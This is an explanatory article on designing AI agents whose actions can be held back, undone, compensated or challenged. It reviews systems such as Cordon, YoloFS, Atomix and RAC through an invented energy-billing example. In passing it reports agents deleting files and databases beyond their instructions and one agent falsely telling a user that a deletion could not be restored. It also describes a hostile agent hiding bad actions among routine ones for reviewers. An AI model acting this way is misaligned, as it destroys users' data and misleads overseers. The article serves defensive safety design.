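# Making the actions of AI agents reversible and open to challenge

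## What it means to reverse or contest an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run code, call online services or send messages in pursuit of a goal someone has set. Companies now give agents access to customer databases, payment systems and email accounts, and the agents sometimes make mistakes when using them. An action is reversible to the extent that someone can undo or offset its effects. It is contestable to the extent that the people it affects can bring a challenge to someone with the power to change it. Software engineers have written mostly about undoing actions, while lawyers and governance scholars have written mostly about challenging them.

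### From a model's output to a change in the world

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the program around the model that carries out its requests. In each request, known as a tool call, the model writes the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, such as an account number and a new status. The harness checks whether the agent has permission, runs the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next request. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that permissions, logs, pauses for approval and rollback all depend on the harness and not on the model alone. The same model's mistakes can therefore be easy to correct in one company's system and impossible to correct in another's.

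Many tool calls, such as reading a file or querying a database, change nothing outside the agent. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) therefore divides an agent's state in two. Epistemic state is the agent's own context, meaning what it has read and concluded so far, and the harness can always roll that back by cutting off the later part. World state is whatever the agent's actions have changed outside the agent, and only some of those changes can be rolled back.

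A wrong answer stays in the conversation until a person acts on it, and that person can doubt it, ask again or ignore it. When an agent acts wrongly, the user faces a change "already made to their files, another system, or another person's affairs", as Wang, Zhu and colleagues write in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). Wrong answers also do harm when people rely on them, but somebody had a chance to check them before anything happened, and an agent working alone removes that chance.

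### The energy account

An invented example makes the distinctions easier to hold on to. An energy company has an agent work through its overdue accounts overnight. One customer's last three payments arrived under an old reference number, and the agent misreads the payment record and takes them for missed. So far the error is only a wrong answer, and a second look would cure it. Then the agent makes four more tool calls:

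- it sets the customer's account to "closed" in the company's database;
- it charges a £40 closing fee to the customer's card;
- it emails the customer to say that the company has closed the account for non-payment;
- it reports a default to a credit reference agency, a firm that collects people's payment histories for lenders to consult.

All four follow from one misreading, and they differ a good deal in what anyone can do about them the next morning.

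### Restoration, compensation and irreversible actions

Restoration means returning the affected state to exactly what it was before the action. Zhai and colleagues formally define an action *a* as reversible if some inverse action *a*⁻¹ exists such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ amounts to doing nothing. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three practical requirements. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever undoes the action must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. Finally, no one outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet the first requirement but not the other two.

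The database edit comes closest to passing. If the company keeps backups for 30 days (an invented figure, like its other internal limits below), an administrator can during that time set the account back to how it stood before the agent changed it. But if the customer has phoned in a new address since the closure, restoring the whole saved record erases that address. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for developers of cloud software, warns that restoring the original state can overwrite changes others have made in the meantime. Exact restoration can also become impossible by the next morning, however good the backup, if an overnight job passes the closure to a metering contractor who acts on it.

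Compensation is a further action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. Computer scientists studied it for business transactions long before AI agents existed. A program can save a checkpoint of its own data and return to it, but the real world "cannot be check-pointed", as Butler, Hoare and Ferreira observed in *A trace semantics for long-running transactions* (2005). They propose that the programmer pair each action with a compensating action that brings the world to "an acceptable approximation" of its earlier state. In their example, a bookshop charges a customer for a book, finds that it cannot supply it, and then refunds the money and sends a letter of apology.

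A refund offsets a £40 fee, although the customer's bank statement will show both entries. If the fee pushed the customer into an overdraft, most people wouldn't call the matter settled until the refund also covered the bank's overdraft charge.

Whether compensation is acceptable depends on who judges it. Zhai and colleagues judge it against what the agent's user has asked for. Waghmare and Sufi ask whether the "principal" accepts the remaining difference, meaning the party whose authority and means of recovery are under assessment. In the energy case, both tests are applied from the company's side, and the customer has no say. The company could refund £40, record the fee as compensated and leave the customer with £25 in overdraft charges. This is one reason why a technical account of reversal is incomplete without some way to object.

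An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo or acceptably compensate for. The standard example is disclosing a secret, since no later action can make the reader forget it. Researchers disagree about how to classify more ordinary actions. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate apps through their screens, treats a mistaken notification the same way. Waghmare and Sufi, by contrast, put the intended delivery of content to outsiders in the most severe of their five classes, even when the sender can delete the stored message.

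The energy company's email suggests that whether a message's effects can be reversed depends on who receives it and what it says. A false closure notice that reaches the customer does little lasting harm if a correction arrives the same day. But if the agent makes the same tool call with an address the customer gave up years ago, a stranger learns about the customer's supposed debts, and a correction can't undo that.

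Reversing the default report involves both correcting the entry on the credit file and undoing what lenders did because of it. The agency can amend the entry, but generally only with permission from the company that supplied it, as the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK consumers and financial firms, explained in a case involving the agency Equifax. If nobody amends it, a default normally stays on file for six years. Lenders may already have acted on the entry by the time it is corrected. Article 19 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation that corrects personal data to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Even so, a bank that withheld a mortgage offer because of the default is unlikely to revive it when it learns of the correction months later.

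Something close to this has happened, though no AI agent was reported to be involved. *Customers fight British Gas billing errors* (Little, 2024) describes how British Gas wrongly reported missed payments by a customer, Alison Greenough, after problems with a direct debit. Greenough discovered the damage while preparing to remortgage the family home and had to accept a loan with far higher repayments. Greenough later received £7,363 in compensation after a claim in the small claims court. This roughly matched the extra cost of the loan, which Greenough put at more than £7,000, but it did not restore the cheaper mortgage or undo what Greenough called the family's "months and months of hell".

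### The recovery window

The time during which someone can still restore or compensate an action is its recovery window. Shi and DiFranzo put the practical question well when they ask what people can undo or repair, "by whom, and within what time". For the energy account the answers look like this, with the company's own time limits invented:

| Effect | What is possible | Who can do it | For how long |
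|---|---|---|---|
| Account set to "closed" | Restoration, with care for later changes | Company staff with access to the database and its backups | 30 days, or until an outside party acts on the closure |
| £40 fee | Compensation by refund, plus any knock-on bank charges | The company | 60 days through the refund system, later by manual payment |
| Email to the customer | Compensation by a correction; nobody can unsend what the customer has read | The company | At any time, but with less effect once the customer has acted on it |
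| Default report | Correction of the entry; at best compensation for loans refused or made dearer | The agency for the entry, with the company's permission; the company for the losses | Up to six years for the entry; for each lender's decision, until the lender relies on it |

A single "undo" button covering all four rows would mislead users. The rollback screen in *Task-State Governance* marks the effects that the system cannot compensate for automatically, so that users do not assume everything can be reversed.

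The window for reversing an action also helps only people who know it is open, and the agent may misinform them. In July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, then told him that nobody could restore it. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, this was false, and Replit's saved checkpoints made it possible to reverse the deletion. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have lost the data permanently.

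### Contestation and the people affected

Contestation is an affected person's challenge to a decision or action, heard by someone with power to change it. Most writing on it concerns algorithmic decisions, such as refusals of credit. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) describe contestability as the ability to contest, appeal or challenge such decisions. They hold that this requires more than an explanation, because people also need a way to object and a process for reviewing the objection.

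Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability more narrowly, as giving people enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. That seems insufficient for agents' actions. The energy customer may know exactly what went wrong and have bank statements proving all three payments, but have nobody to show them to. Huang and Grote's distinction between contestation and recourse is more helpful. Recourse aims at a better decision next time, while contestation aims to change one already made. Advice to pay on time for the next six months would be recourse, which doesn't help a customer who has always paid on time.

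The affected person is anyone the action bears on, whether or not they use the agent or know that it exists. Wang and colleagues recount a case in which an agent, while trying out what it could do with a booking system, removed another member from a waitlist. When asked to undo this, the agent reported that it could not restore the person's place. That member had no connection with the agent or its user, and so had no obvious way to find out what had happened or object to it. A partner applying for the same mortgage is in a similar position and receives nothing, whereas the energy customer at least receives an email.

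### Why the two properties come apart

Three days after the closure in the energy case, every effect that could ever be reversed still can be. The backup exists, the fee can be refunded, and the credit agency will amend its file if the company asks. An administrator could do most of the work in a morning. But the customer can't reply to the email, log in to the closed account, or get past the telephone menu without an active account number, so nobody with the power to reverse the action knows that there is anything to reverse.

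Even a clear process for contesting an action can fail if one party declines to act. For wrong credit entries, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, directs people to the agency or the organisation that supplied the data, and it takes complaints about obvious errors that both refuse to correct. In another case before the Financial Ombudsman Service, a man had left his energy supplier during a dispute over the final bill and later found missed payments on his file at the credit agency TransUnion. TransUnion raised the matter with the supplier, which did not consent to a change, so the agency could not remove the entries, even though deleting them posed no technical difficulty.

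The opposite failure is a complaint that succeeds too late. Suppose the energy customer finds a working telephone number and complains on day 10. In July 2026, customers had to allow their supplier eight weeks before taking a case to the Energy Ombudsman, which hears unresolved disputes with UK energy suppliers (Energy Ombudsman, 2026). Under measures that the ombudsman welcomed in *Fairer, faster redress for energy consumers* (2026), the wait is due to fall to six weeks, with four more for the ombudsman to resolve the case. Even then, a decision could come as late as day 80, and the company's backup expired on day 30. The customer could win on every point and get a new account, a refund, a corrected credit file and compensation, but still not get the old record back.

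The recovery window opens when the agent acts, but customers can complain only after they notice something, which may take months for a credit entry. Shi and DiFranzo therefore want companies to keep evidence long enough for people to discover an effect and respond, and to preserve the relevant records once a dispute begins. If such a rule had also covered the backup, it would have frozen it on day 10, with 20 days left.

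### Three views of where protection should come from

One approach is to hold an action's effects in a pending state until a check releases them, known as a staged commit, and to keep the means to undo whatever gets through. Another is to have the agent ask a person before any step above a set level of risk, called the confirmation threshold. A third is to give affected people a right to challenge what the agent did, as Article 22 of the GDPR does for certain decisions taken without meaningful human involvement. In the energy case, the first would have held the default report until morning, the second would have sent a question to someone in the billing department, and the third would have given the customer a hearing. Few people would reject any of these outright, but they disagree about how much to rely on each. The answer depends largely on two questions of fact. The first is whether people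 or software can recognise irreversible actions in advance. If they cannot, the agent will ask about the wrong steps, and the system will hold back the wrong effects. The second is how often people can recover from agents' failures. If they nearly always can, constant requests for approval are mostly a nuisance. If recovery often fails or comes too late, prevention matters more, and a successful challenge will often end in a payment instead of a reopened account.

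## Holding an agent's effects back until they are checked

Nobody has to undo an effect that has not been released. If the energy company's harness had held the agent's four tool calls overnight, a billing clerk could have cancelled them in the morning, and the customer would never have heard about them. Staging works even for irreversible actions such as sending an email, because a clerk can delete the email from the queue before it goes out.

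Holding effects back also gives the checker better evidence. The checker can inspect a staged result to see which files a command changed and which messages it would send, rather than having to guess what the command will do before approving it. How much protection this gives depends on what the check examines and whether the task can wait for it.

### What a database transaction guarantees

The idea comes from databases. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a transaction as a group of changes that is atomic, meaning that either all the changes happen or none do; consistent, meaning that the result obeys the database's rules; and durable, meaning that its effects survive a crash once it commits. To make this possible, the system writes a log entry for each change with enough information to reverse it. Gray compared the log to the string that let Theseus retrace his steps out of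 the Labyrinth. Retracing his steps did not revive the Minotaur, which "was not a protected object", and a log likewise cannot reverse changes to things the system does not protect.

Gray called actions of that sort "real" actions, and gave the example of a cash dispenser paying out. The system must defer them until the transaction commits, so it keeps a list of them and carries them out only after everything else has succeeded. The systems in this section apply versions of that rule to AI agents.

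The guarantees fail when a task calls outside services, because a database can roll back only its own operations. If a program sends a message during a transaction and the commit then fails, the message has already gone out, as freeCodeCamp's *How to fix the dual write problem in Node JS* explains. Keeping the transaction open during the outside call also locks the records involved, so everyone else who needs them has to wait.

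Gray saw the same difficulty on a larger scale when a travel agent books flights, a car and hotel rooms for one trip. The customer thinks of the trip as a single transaction, but each airline and hotel treats its own booking as complete. The travel agent can't abort those bookings unilaterally and has to cancel them one by one. The trip also takes days to arrange, while the database transactions of 1981 lasted a second or two. An AI agent working through overdue accounts faces much the same problem, because card networks and credit agencies won't wait for it to finish.

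### The energy account with an outbox

Richardson's *Pattern: Transactional outbox* (2025) describes a standard way for software developers to tie messages to a database transaction. The program stores each message in a database table, the outbox, as part of the same transaction that changes the business records. A separate program, the relay, then reads the table and sends the messages. If the transaction fails, the database also discards the outbox entry, so the message is never sent.

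For an agent, the company would add a check before the commit and keep the account change private until then. The night's work (with invented times) would run like this:

1. At 1 a.m. the agent misreads the payment record and asks to close the account. The harness writes "closed" to a shadow copy, a private version of the record that the agent can read back. The metering contractor's overnight job still sees an open account.
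2. The agent asks for the £40 charge, the email and the default report. The harness puts all three in the outbox, along with the payment records behind them, and tells the agent that they are queued.
3. At 7 a.m. a check examines the four effects together.
4. If the check fails, the harness discards the shadow copy and empties the outbox. If it passes, the harness updates the real account and the relay sends the rest.

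A poor check at step 3 would let everything through, because the agent has permission to close accounts, £40 is the correct fee, and the email follows the company's template. To catch the error, the check would have to search the company's bank receipts for payments that match this customer's bills but belong to no current account. It would find three under the old reference number. Staging provides the time to run such a check, but somebody still has to think of it and write it.

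Release can also go wrong. Richardson warns that the relay may crash after sending a message but before recording that it did so, and then send it again. A duplicate charge would take another £40, which is worse than the nuisance of a duplicate email. The usual remedy is to give each message an identifier so that the receiving system can ignore repeats. The default report is the hardest of the three to correct, so the company should send it last, after the other steps have succeeded.

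### Cordon: checking the whole task before commit

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system of this kind for agents in general. Their opening example is an agent that investigates a computer outage. It reads logs that contain an API key (a password that programs use), summarises them, writes a note and prepares a message to the on-call team. Each step is reasonable, and the leak can be seen only by following the key from the logs to the message. Cordon therefore checks the task as a whole instead of approving one tool call at a time.

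Cordon sits at the point where the harness passes on tool calls, and it assigns each call to a transaction for the current task. File changes go into shadow state, which only later steps of the same task can see. Outward actions go into an outbox, each with its destination, its content and a key to prevent duplicates. Cordon also records which results fed into which later steps, so a summary of a log that contained a secret still counts as derived from that secret, even if the summary does not include it.

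Chen and colleagues write the condition for committing a task *T* as:

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

Here *C*ₜ stands for the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time *t*. *E* is the set of outward effects, and *W* and *D* are the local writes and deletions. A task may commit only if it satisfies the rules in force at that moment, its outward effects are all still pending, and its local changes can still be undone. The time matters because a user may withdraw an instruction between 1 a.m. and 7 a.m. If the task passes, Cordon copies the approved changes into the real workspace and releases the queued effects; otherwise, it discards both. Once an effect has left the outbox, Cordon only provides a record of what happened and does not guarantee that the effect can be undone.

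The main test used 45 workflows in areas such as coding, customer support and office work, each containing a risk. Some ran an innocent-looking command that wrote to a sensitive file. Others sent out information derived from a secret, or deleted far more files than the task called for. Without Cordon, the harmful effect went through in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences, including prompt guards, sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14, detected five after the event and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit.

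That result is impressive but narrow, because Chen and colleagues built the workflows themselves around five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules check for. None of the five is a plain factual mistake. Cordon would stop the energy agent from emailing a password to the customer, but it would probably let the wrongful closure through unless the company added its own check on payments.

Cordon modestly increased the average task time, from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, when the approver agreed to all 45 requests across the 45 workflows. When the approver refused risky steps, there were 36 requests and the average fell to 23.6 seconds, because Cordon cut the harmful runs short. A company whose agents mostly do harmless work is unlikely to see that saving. These times include the wait for approval, so the approver must have answered within seconds, and a clerk could not respond that quickly at 1 a.m. Cordon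 did not visibly lower the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks. The agent passed 90% of a set of customer-service tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and passed all of a set of command-line tasks either way.

Chen and colleagues also scripted five failures and ran 15 trials of undoing them. Discarding the shadow state took about four thousandths of a second, left no stray changes, and let the task resume every time. The restore and reset commands in Git, the version-control tool most programmers use, typically left 73 differences behind, and the task never resumed successfully. Those commands ignore untracked files, and an agent can create many of them.

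### YoloFS: letting the agent see its own damage

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, take staging further, but only for files. They studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and concluded that neither users nor agents can reliably tell what a command will do to a disk. Their solution, YoloFS, is a filesystem, the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files, so it detects every command's effects on files, however the agent phrases the command.

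YoloFS saves each change in a separate store and leaves the original files unchanged until the user commits the changes. The agent cannot commit its own work. After every command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned attempt so the user can still see what went wrong.

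Reads need different treatment because they cannot be undone once the agent has seen a secret. When an agent tries to read a file the user has not yet made a decision about, YoloFS pauses the read and asks the user about that file or folder. The user can allow the read once, refuse it, or turn the answer into a lasting rule, such as allowing reads but not writes. A rule for a folder covers everything inside unless a more specific rule overrides it. Users can change the rules at any point in the run, so they don't have to predict at the start every file the agent might need.

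In the first experiment, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked on 11 routine jobs whose commands did hidden damage. One tool for tidying code, for instance, also deleted documentation. In some jobs the agent could have found the cause by reading a short script, while in others it was inside a compiled program. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided harm in only one job, where it took the program apart and asked the user before going on. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight jobs without being prompted to look. In one case, it saw that a tool for checking code had deleted two files, reasoned that this was unusual, and undid the deletions.

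In the other three jobs, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be a normal part of deployment. The damage stayed staged, so a user could still have rejected it. But an automated program stood in for the user throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that a real person would have noticed damage the agent had judged to be fine. The projects were also tiny, between 10 and 41 lines of code, and two missing files are much easier to spot in a project that size than among thousands of changes.

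The second experiment measured how this protection affected 112 ordinary file tasks, such as copying, moving and searching. Claude Code succeeded in 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without. It needed the user's attention 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9, mainly because YoloFS does not prompt the user about changes inside the project. OpenAI's Codex, which runs commands in a restricted environment first, also averaged 0.4.

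### When an effect may be released

YoloFS leaves the final decision to the user, and Cordon leaves it to a set of rules about the task. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, concentrate on timing. When several agents work at once, one may act on information that another is about to change. Atomix puts tasks in order and releases a task's effects only when no earlier task can still interfere with them. The program that coordinates the agents first seals the task, which means that the task can add no further reads or effects. The task *T* may then commit only when:

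frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every *r* in *R*(*T*)

*R*(*T*) is everything the task has read or might change, and *e*(*T*) is its place in the order. The frontier of a resource *r*, such as one customer's account, marks the point up to which all earlier work on it has finished. Suppose task 5 records a late payment while task 6 is closing the same account for non-payment. Task 6 has to wait for task 5 to finish. If task 5 changes the payment record that task 6 has already read, Atomix aborts the closure.

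Atomix carries out reversible actions, such as a hotel reservation, immediately and cancels them if the task later fails. It holds irreversible ones, such as an email, and gives the agent a substitute reply saying that the message is queued. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this in 500 trials where the email should not have gone out, because the task failed or someone had reason to cancel it. Atomix sent none of these emails, and it delivered every legitimate email in 500 matching trials. A system that relied on compensating afterwards sent 400 of the 500 unwanted emails. But Atomix depends on irreversible actions being labelled correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email, 300 unwanted emails went out.

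Software of this kind also cannot prevent a task from sending one irreversible message and then failing to send a second. When this happens, Atomix records the partial result and reports it to a person.

Atomix takes no view on whether an email is true, although a company can attach its own check before the commit. *Agentic Transaction*, by Sun, Wang and Li (2026), concerns exactly that check. Their agent analyses data in cycles. It explores the data, runs some code and validates the result, and only validated results enter its workspace and memory. Part of the validation measures whether the evidence made any difference. A small language model calculates how probable it finds the agent's code:

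confidence = exp((1/*n*) Σ log *pᵢ*)

This is the geometric average of the probabilities *pᵢ* that the model gives to the *n* tokens, or pieces of text, in the code. The system calculates it once with the evidence from the exploration and once without. If the two figures are close, the code probably doesn't depend on the evidence, and the agent has to try again, up to twice.

On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, this agent scored 74.6% against 64.0% for Claude Code when both ran on the same Qwen model. With a different model, GLM-5.2, the scores were closer, at 77.4% and 74.2%. The agent needed more than twice as many steps as Claude Code, and the cost per task rose from 8 to 10 cents with Qwen and from 12 to 61 cents with GLM. When Sun and colleagues let the results of failed attempts into the workspace on one group of tasks, the score dropped from 90.0% to 78.3%. Holding back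 bad results therefore seems to help the agent's later work. But the tasks ended in an analysis rather than a payment or an email, so they don't test the release of outward actions.

The two designs would catch different errors in the energy case. Atomix would stop a closure if another agent updated the payment record during the night, but not if the record was unchanged and the agent had misread it. A check on evidence might catch the misreading.

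### Drafts, bins and pull requests

Many familiar features already hold effects back. The blogger miclchen, in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, proposes that harnesses use them wherever they exist. A request to send an email would create a draft, a meeting would go into the calendar as tentative, and a chat message would be scheduled for later. If nobody checks, a draft stays unsent, but a delayed message goes out when the time expires. Gmail's "undo send" lasts 30 seconds at most, which is long enough for a person who spots a typing error but useless for an agent that works overnight.

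Soft deletion hides a file or moves it to a bin at once but waits a set time before destroying it, so only the irreversible step is delayed. Keeping old versions works in a similar way. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that in November 2026 Claude also deleted a year of lecture notes. According to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, the professor, William Baude, recovered the files from Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach. Git's history gives weaker protection because it normally sits in an ordinary folder that the agent can also delete.

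A staging area also has to contain an agent's changes without relying on the agent to stay inside it. Cross describes another case, from September 2026, in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 real files in 103 seconds despite instructions to change only a test copy. A Windows directory junction, which links one folder to another, led it to misjudge where the copy ended. YoloFS runs only on Linux, so it couldn't have protected that computer, but a similar filesystem covering the whole disk would stage such deletions wherever a link led.

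In a dry run, a program lists what it would do without doing it. This works well for a bulk deletion, although the data may change before the real run. Pull requests come closest to a full staged commit. The agent edits a separate branch of the code, other people see the exact differences, and the changes take effect when someone merges them. But a pull request holds back only changes to the code, so a test that the agent runs on its branch can still charge a real card if the test has the company's live payment credentials.

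### Objections and the designers' replies

Some tasks can't continue without a real answer from an outside service. For example, an agent can't plan a trip around a hotel room without knowing whether the hotel has one. Atomix makes the reservation immediately and holds back only the confirmation email. The hotel and anyone else outside the system can therefore see the booking before the task has passed its checks, and if the task fails, Atomix has to cancel the booking. A provisional booking that lapses unless the customer confirms it is a better option, but only some services offer one.

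Queued actions can also confuse the agent, which may write a follow-up to an email that nobody has received yet. miclchen suggests either telling the agent what is pending or letting it work as though the queued actions had been carried out, and concedes that both can fail. The second option is riskier if a reviewer later rejects the first email and approves the follow-up. Cordon reduces this risk by validating the task as one unit, so a failed check also discards later steps.

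Disclosure is a harder problem, because even a web search that changes nothing tells the search company what the agent is working on. YoloFS asks before sensitive reads, and Cordon blocks network access by default for the commands it runs, then opens it to listed addresses when a tool needs it. Staging can't replace these access controls, a point miclchen makes with a calculation. If monitoring and reversal were independent safeguards, catching a share *p* of bad actions and being able to reverse a share *r* of actions would leave a risk of (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), or 1% when both are 90%. They aren't independent, because an agent that is trying to leak information will look for the channel that nobody holds back, and leaks are often hard for monitors to spot as well.

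Delay can also do harm. Reporting a default can wait until morning with almost no harm to the energy company, but holding back a credit for a customer whose prepayment meter has run out could leave a household without heating all night. In Atomix, an agent that hangs can also block other agents that need the same record until a time limit expires. To limit this harm, miclchen proposes sorting actions by risk, so that harmless ones go straight through and urgent ones get a faster review. That seems right, but someone has to classify the actions beforehand, and the Atomix experiment with the mislabelled email shows what can happen when a classification is wrong.

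Finally, a reviewer may approve a large batch without checking it carefully. miclchen imagines a recruiting agent that leaves 17 actions for review and guesses that a person could skim them in three to five minutes. miclchen accepts that a hostile agent could exploit skimming by building up a record of harmless requests and then slipping a bad one into a long list. YoloFS reduces what reaches the reviewer by letting the agent clean up its own mistakes first and then showing the net change to each file. Cordon ties each approval to one action, one destination and a limited time, so that a careless "yes" doesn't cover anything else. Neither team tested its review step with real people, who may tire of approving things. If the energy agent closes 300 accounts overnight and 299 closures are correct, a clerk who sees 300 identical lines will probably approve them all. Listing accounts with possible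 unmatched payments first would give the clerk a reason to check the incorrect closure.

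## Undoing and compensating for actions already taken

Some useful actions, such as a hotel booking or an urgent meter credit, can't wait for a check. Instead, the agent can act at once while the harness records what changed, which further action would offset the change, and the details that action needs, such as a booking reference. These records also help repair mistakes that get past a check, as the energy agent's misreading easily could. But other people may see a mistake and act on it before anyone repairs it.

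### Sagas

The standard method is the saga, which the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987. As Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues explain in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), a saga splits one long transaction into smaller ones. Each of these commits separately and comes with a compensating action. In their example, an agent books a flight and a hotel for a trip and then fails to book a car. If *T* stands for a step and *C* for its compensation, the saga runs:

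*T*₁ (book flight) → *T*₂ (book hotel) → *T*₃ (book car, fails) → *C*₂ (cancel hotel) → *C*₁ (cancel flight)

The compensations run in reverse because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, if the hotel gives a discount to passengers on that flight, cancelling the flight first could leave the customer with a full-price room, at least until the room is cancelled too.

A failed step may also have partly succeeded. If the connection drops after the hotel accepts a booking but before its reply arrives, the agent gets an error even though the customer has a room. In Restate's *Rollback on Failures*, a guide for software developers, the agent therefore adds each cancellation to a list before it makes the booking. The cancellation then has to work even if there is no booking to cancel.

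Unlike a database transaction, a saga exposes the result of each step before the whole saga is finished. If the agent booked the last room, the hotel may have turned away another guest before the agent cancelled, and cancelling doesn't help that guest.

Applied to the energy account, a saga would work in reverse order, withdrawing the default report, sending a correction, refunding the £40 and then reopening the account. Withdrawing the default report first is sensible, since lenders may consult it at any moment. But the customer would read in the correction that everything was fine before the company had refunded the money or reopened the account, so it would be better to send it last. Strict reverse order usually works well for bookings that depend on one another, but not for messages that describe the other steps.

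### Repeated payments and idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an account to "closed" is idempotent, but charging £40 is not.

This matters whenever a program restarts. Suppose the energy company's harness crashes just after the charge, and the company restores the agent from a checkpoint taken a minute earlier. The restored context contains an account to close and a fee to collect, but no record of the payment, so the agent charges the card again. The checkpoint correctly restored the agent's state from before the payment, but it did not reverse the first charge at the customer's bank.

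The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment service recognize a repeated request. The service stores the key with the result of the charge, and if the same key arrives again, it returns that result without charging again. For an agent, the harness should create the key from facts that stay the same between attempts, such as the account number and the reason for the charge. If the model made up a new key for each attempt, the service would treat every attempt as a new payment. The company also has to keep its record of keys outside the checkpoint, or restoring the checkpoint would erase the record.

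Compensations also need protection against running twice, as Restate points out, because a program may have to retry them. A refund sent twice costs the company £80. ACRFence, a 2026 design that Waghmare and Sufi discuss, records irreversible effects so that a restored agent does not blindly repeat them. An attacker can also misuse rollback, so restoring the right state does not by itself make a system secure.

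### Where the compensating action comes from

A programmer who writes a fixed booking program can write the cancellations at the same time. But an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody knows beforehand which compensations it will need or in what order.

*CoAgent* (2026), a system for several agents working at once, requires whoever builds a tool to write three parts: "prepare" saves whatever a reversal would need, "exec" makes the change, and "reverse" undoes it. For a command that deletes a database, "prepare" copies the whole database first, because no program can reconstruct it afterwards. Outside emails and payments are labelled "unrecoverable" and, much as in Atomix, wait until every agent earlier in the order has committed. *CoAgent* deletes the saved material once the agent's session commits, so it protects against conflicts during the work but would not help an energy customer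 who complains on day 10.

SagaLLM (2025), by Edward Chang and Longling Geng, relies more on a language model. According to Perera and colleagues, the model writes a plan, a person validates it, and the model turns it into code with a compensation for each operation. If a step fails, the program runs the compensations in reverse order, and SagaLLM makes a new plan.

STRATUS (2025) uses agents to repair faults in cloud computing systems. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), it groups repairs into limited transactions and saves a checkpoint for each, while a separate undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken. A score for the severity of the fault determines whether a transaction commits or the undo agent reverses it. Unlike an error message, this score can flag a repair that runs without errors but makes an outage worse. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a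 review of research on cloud software, found that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

Robust Agent Compensation, or RAC, leaves the agent as it is and adds a log. When a tool call fails, RAC works through these steps:

1. It retries the call if the fault looks temporary.
2. It asks a language model for an alternative tool and tries that.
3. If both fail, it reads the log, works out which actions depended on which, and compensates for all of them in reverse order.
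4. It adds an account of what happened to the agent's context, so that the agent does not, for instance, charge a change fee for a change that RAC has just reversed.

RAC can take its pairs of actions, such as "book flight" and "cancel flight", from the application's developer or the tool's own description. If neither provides a pair, it queries a language model. If that also fails, RAC treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a print command, since a system that stopped whenever it couldn't find an "unprint" command would be unusable. But this is dangerous for email, which also has no obvious opposite. If nobody had listed a correction as the compensation for the energy company's email, RAC could reverse everything else and leave the false notice uncorrected. In the published pseudocode, if a compensation fails, the rollback ends and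 the user gets an error, so any earlier actions stay in place until somebody deals with them.

### How well automatic compensation works

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with ordinary agents. On simulated telephone-company support tasks, RAC completed the job in 99% of runs and SagaLLM in 2%. Their official success rates were 99% and 100%, because the test also counts a run as a success if the agent declines the task and leaves no side effects. But RAC used 176,000 tokens per task, compared with 100,000 for SagaLLM.

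The more relevant tests introduced failures that the instructions did not mention. In one, the agent was asked to book flights for three people, but the researchers rigged the system to refuse the last booking, so the agent had to cancel the other two. In nine runs across three such tasks with the Gemini 2.5 Flash model, RAC handled eight correctly, SagaLLM four, and an ordinary agent with recovery instructions in its prompt three. SagaLLM was weak at replanning. When the researchers removed its limits on one task, it made 10 new plans and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up.

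These results favour RAC less than they seem to. SagaLLM's published code did not run properly, so Perera and colleagues repaired it, and its developers might have done so differently. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4, RAC and the ordinary agent with recovery instructions each handled six of the nine runs. Every system failed all three attempts at the group booking, which is almost the textbook case for a saga. Perera and colleagues attribute the failures with the stronger model to hallucination. RAC's log is ordinary software, but in these tests a language model chose the compensations and supplied their inputs.

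Kang and colleagues tested a simpler registry of compensations, adapted from SagaLLM, with six models on airline, retail and telephone support. The registry raised the average task score in 7 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. It helped the weaker models on airline tasks, but lowered one stronger model's score on retail tasks from 0.455 to 0.211. These scores measure whether the agent did its job, so a safeguard that prevented harm could still lower them. However, they suggest that compensation can interfere with a capable agent's work.

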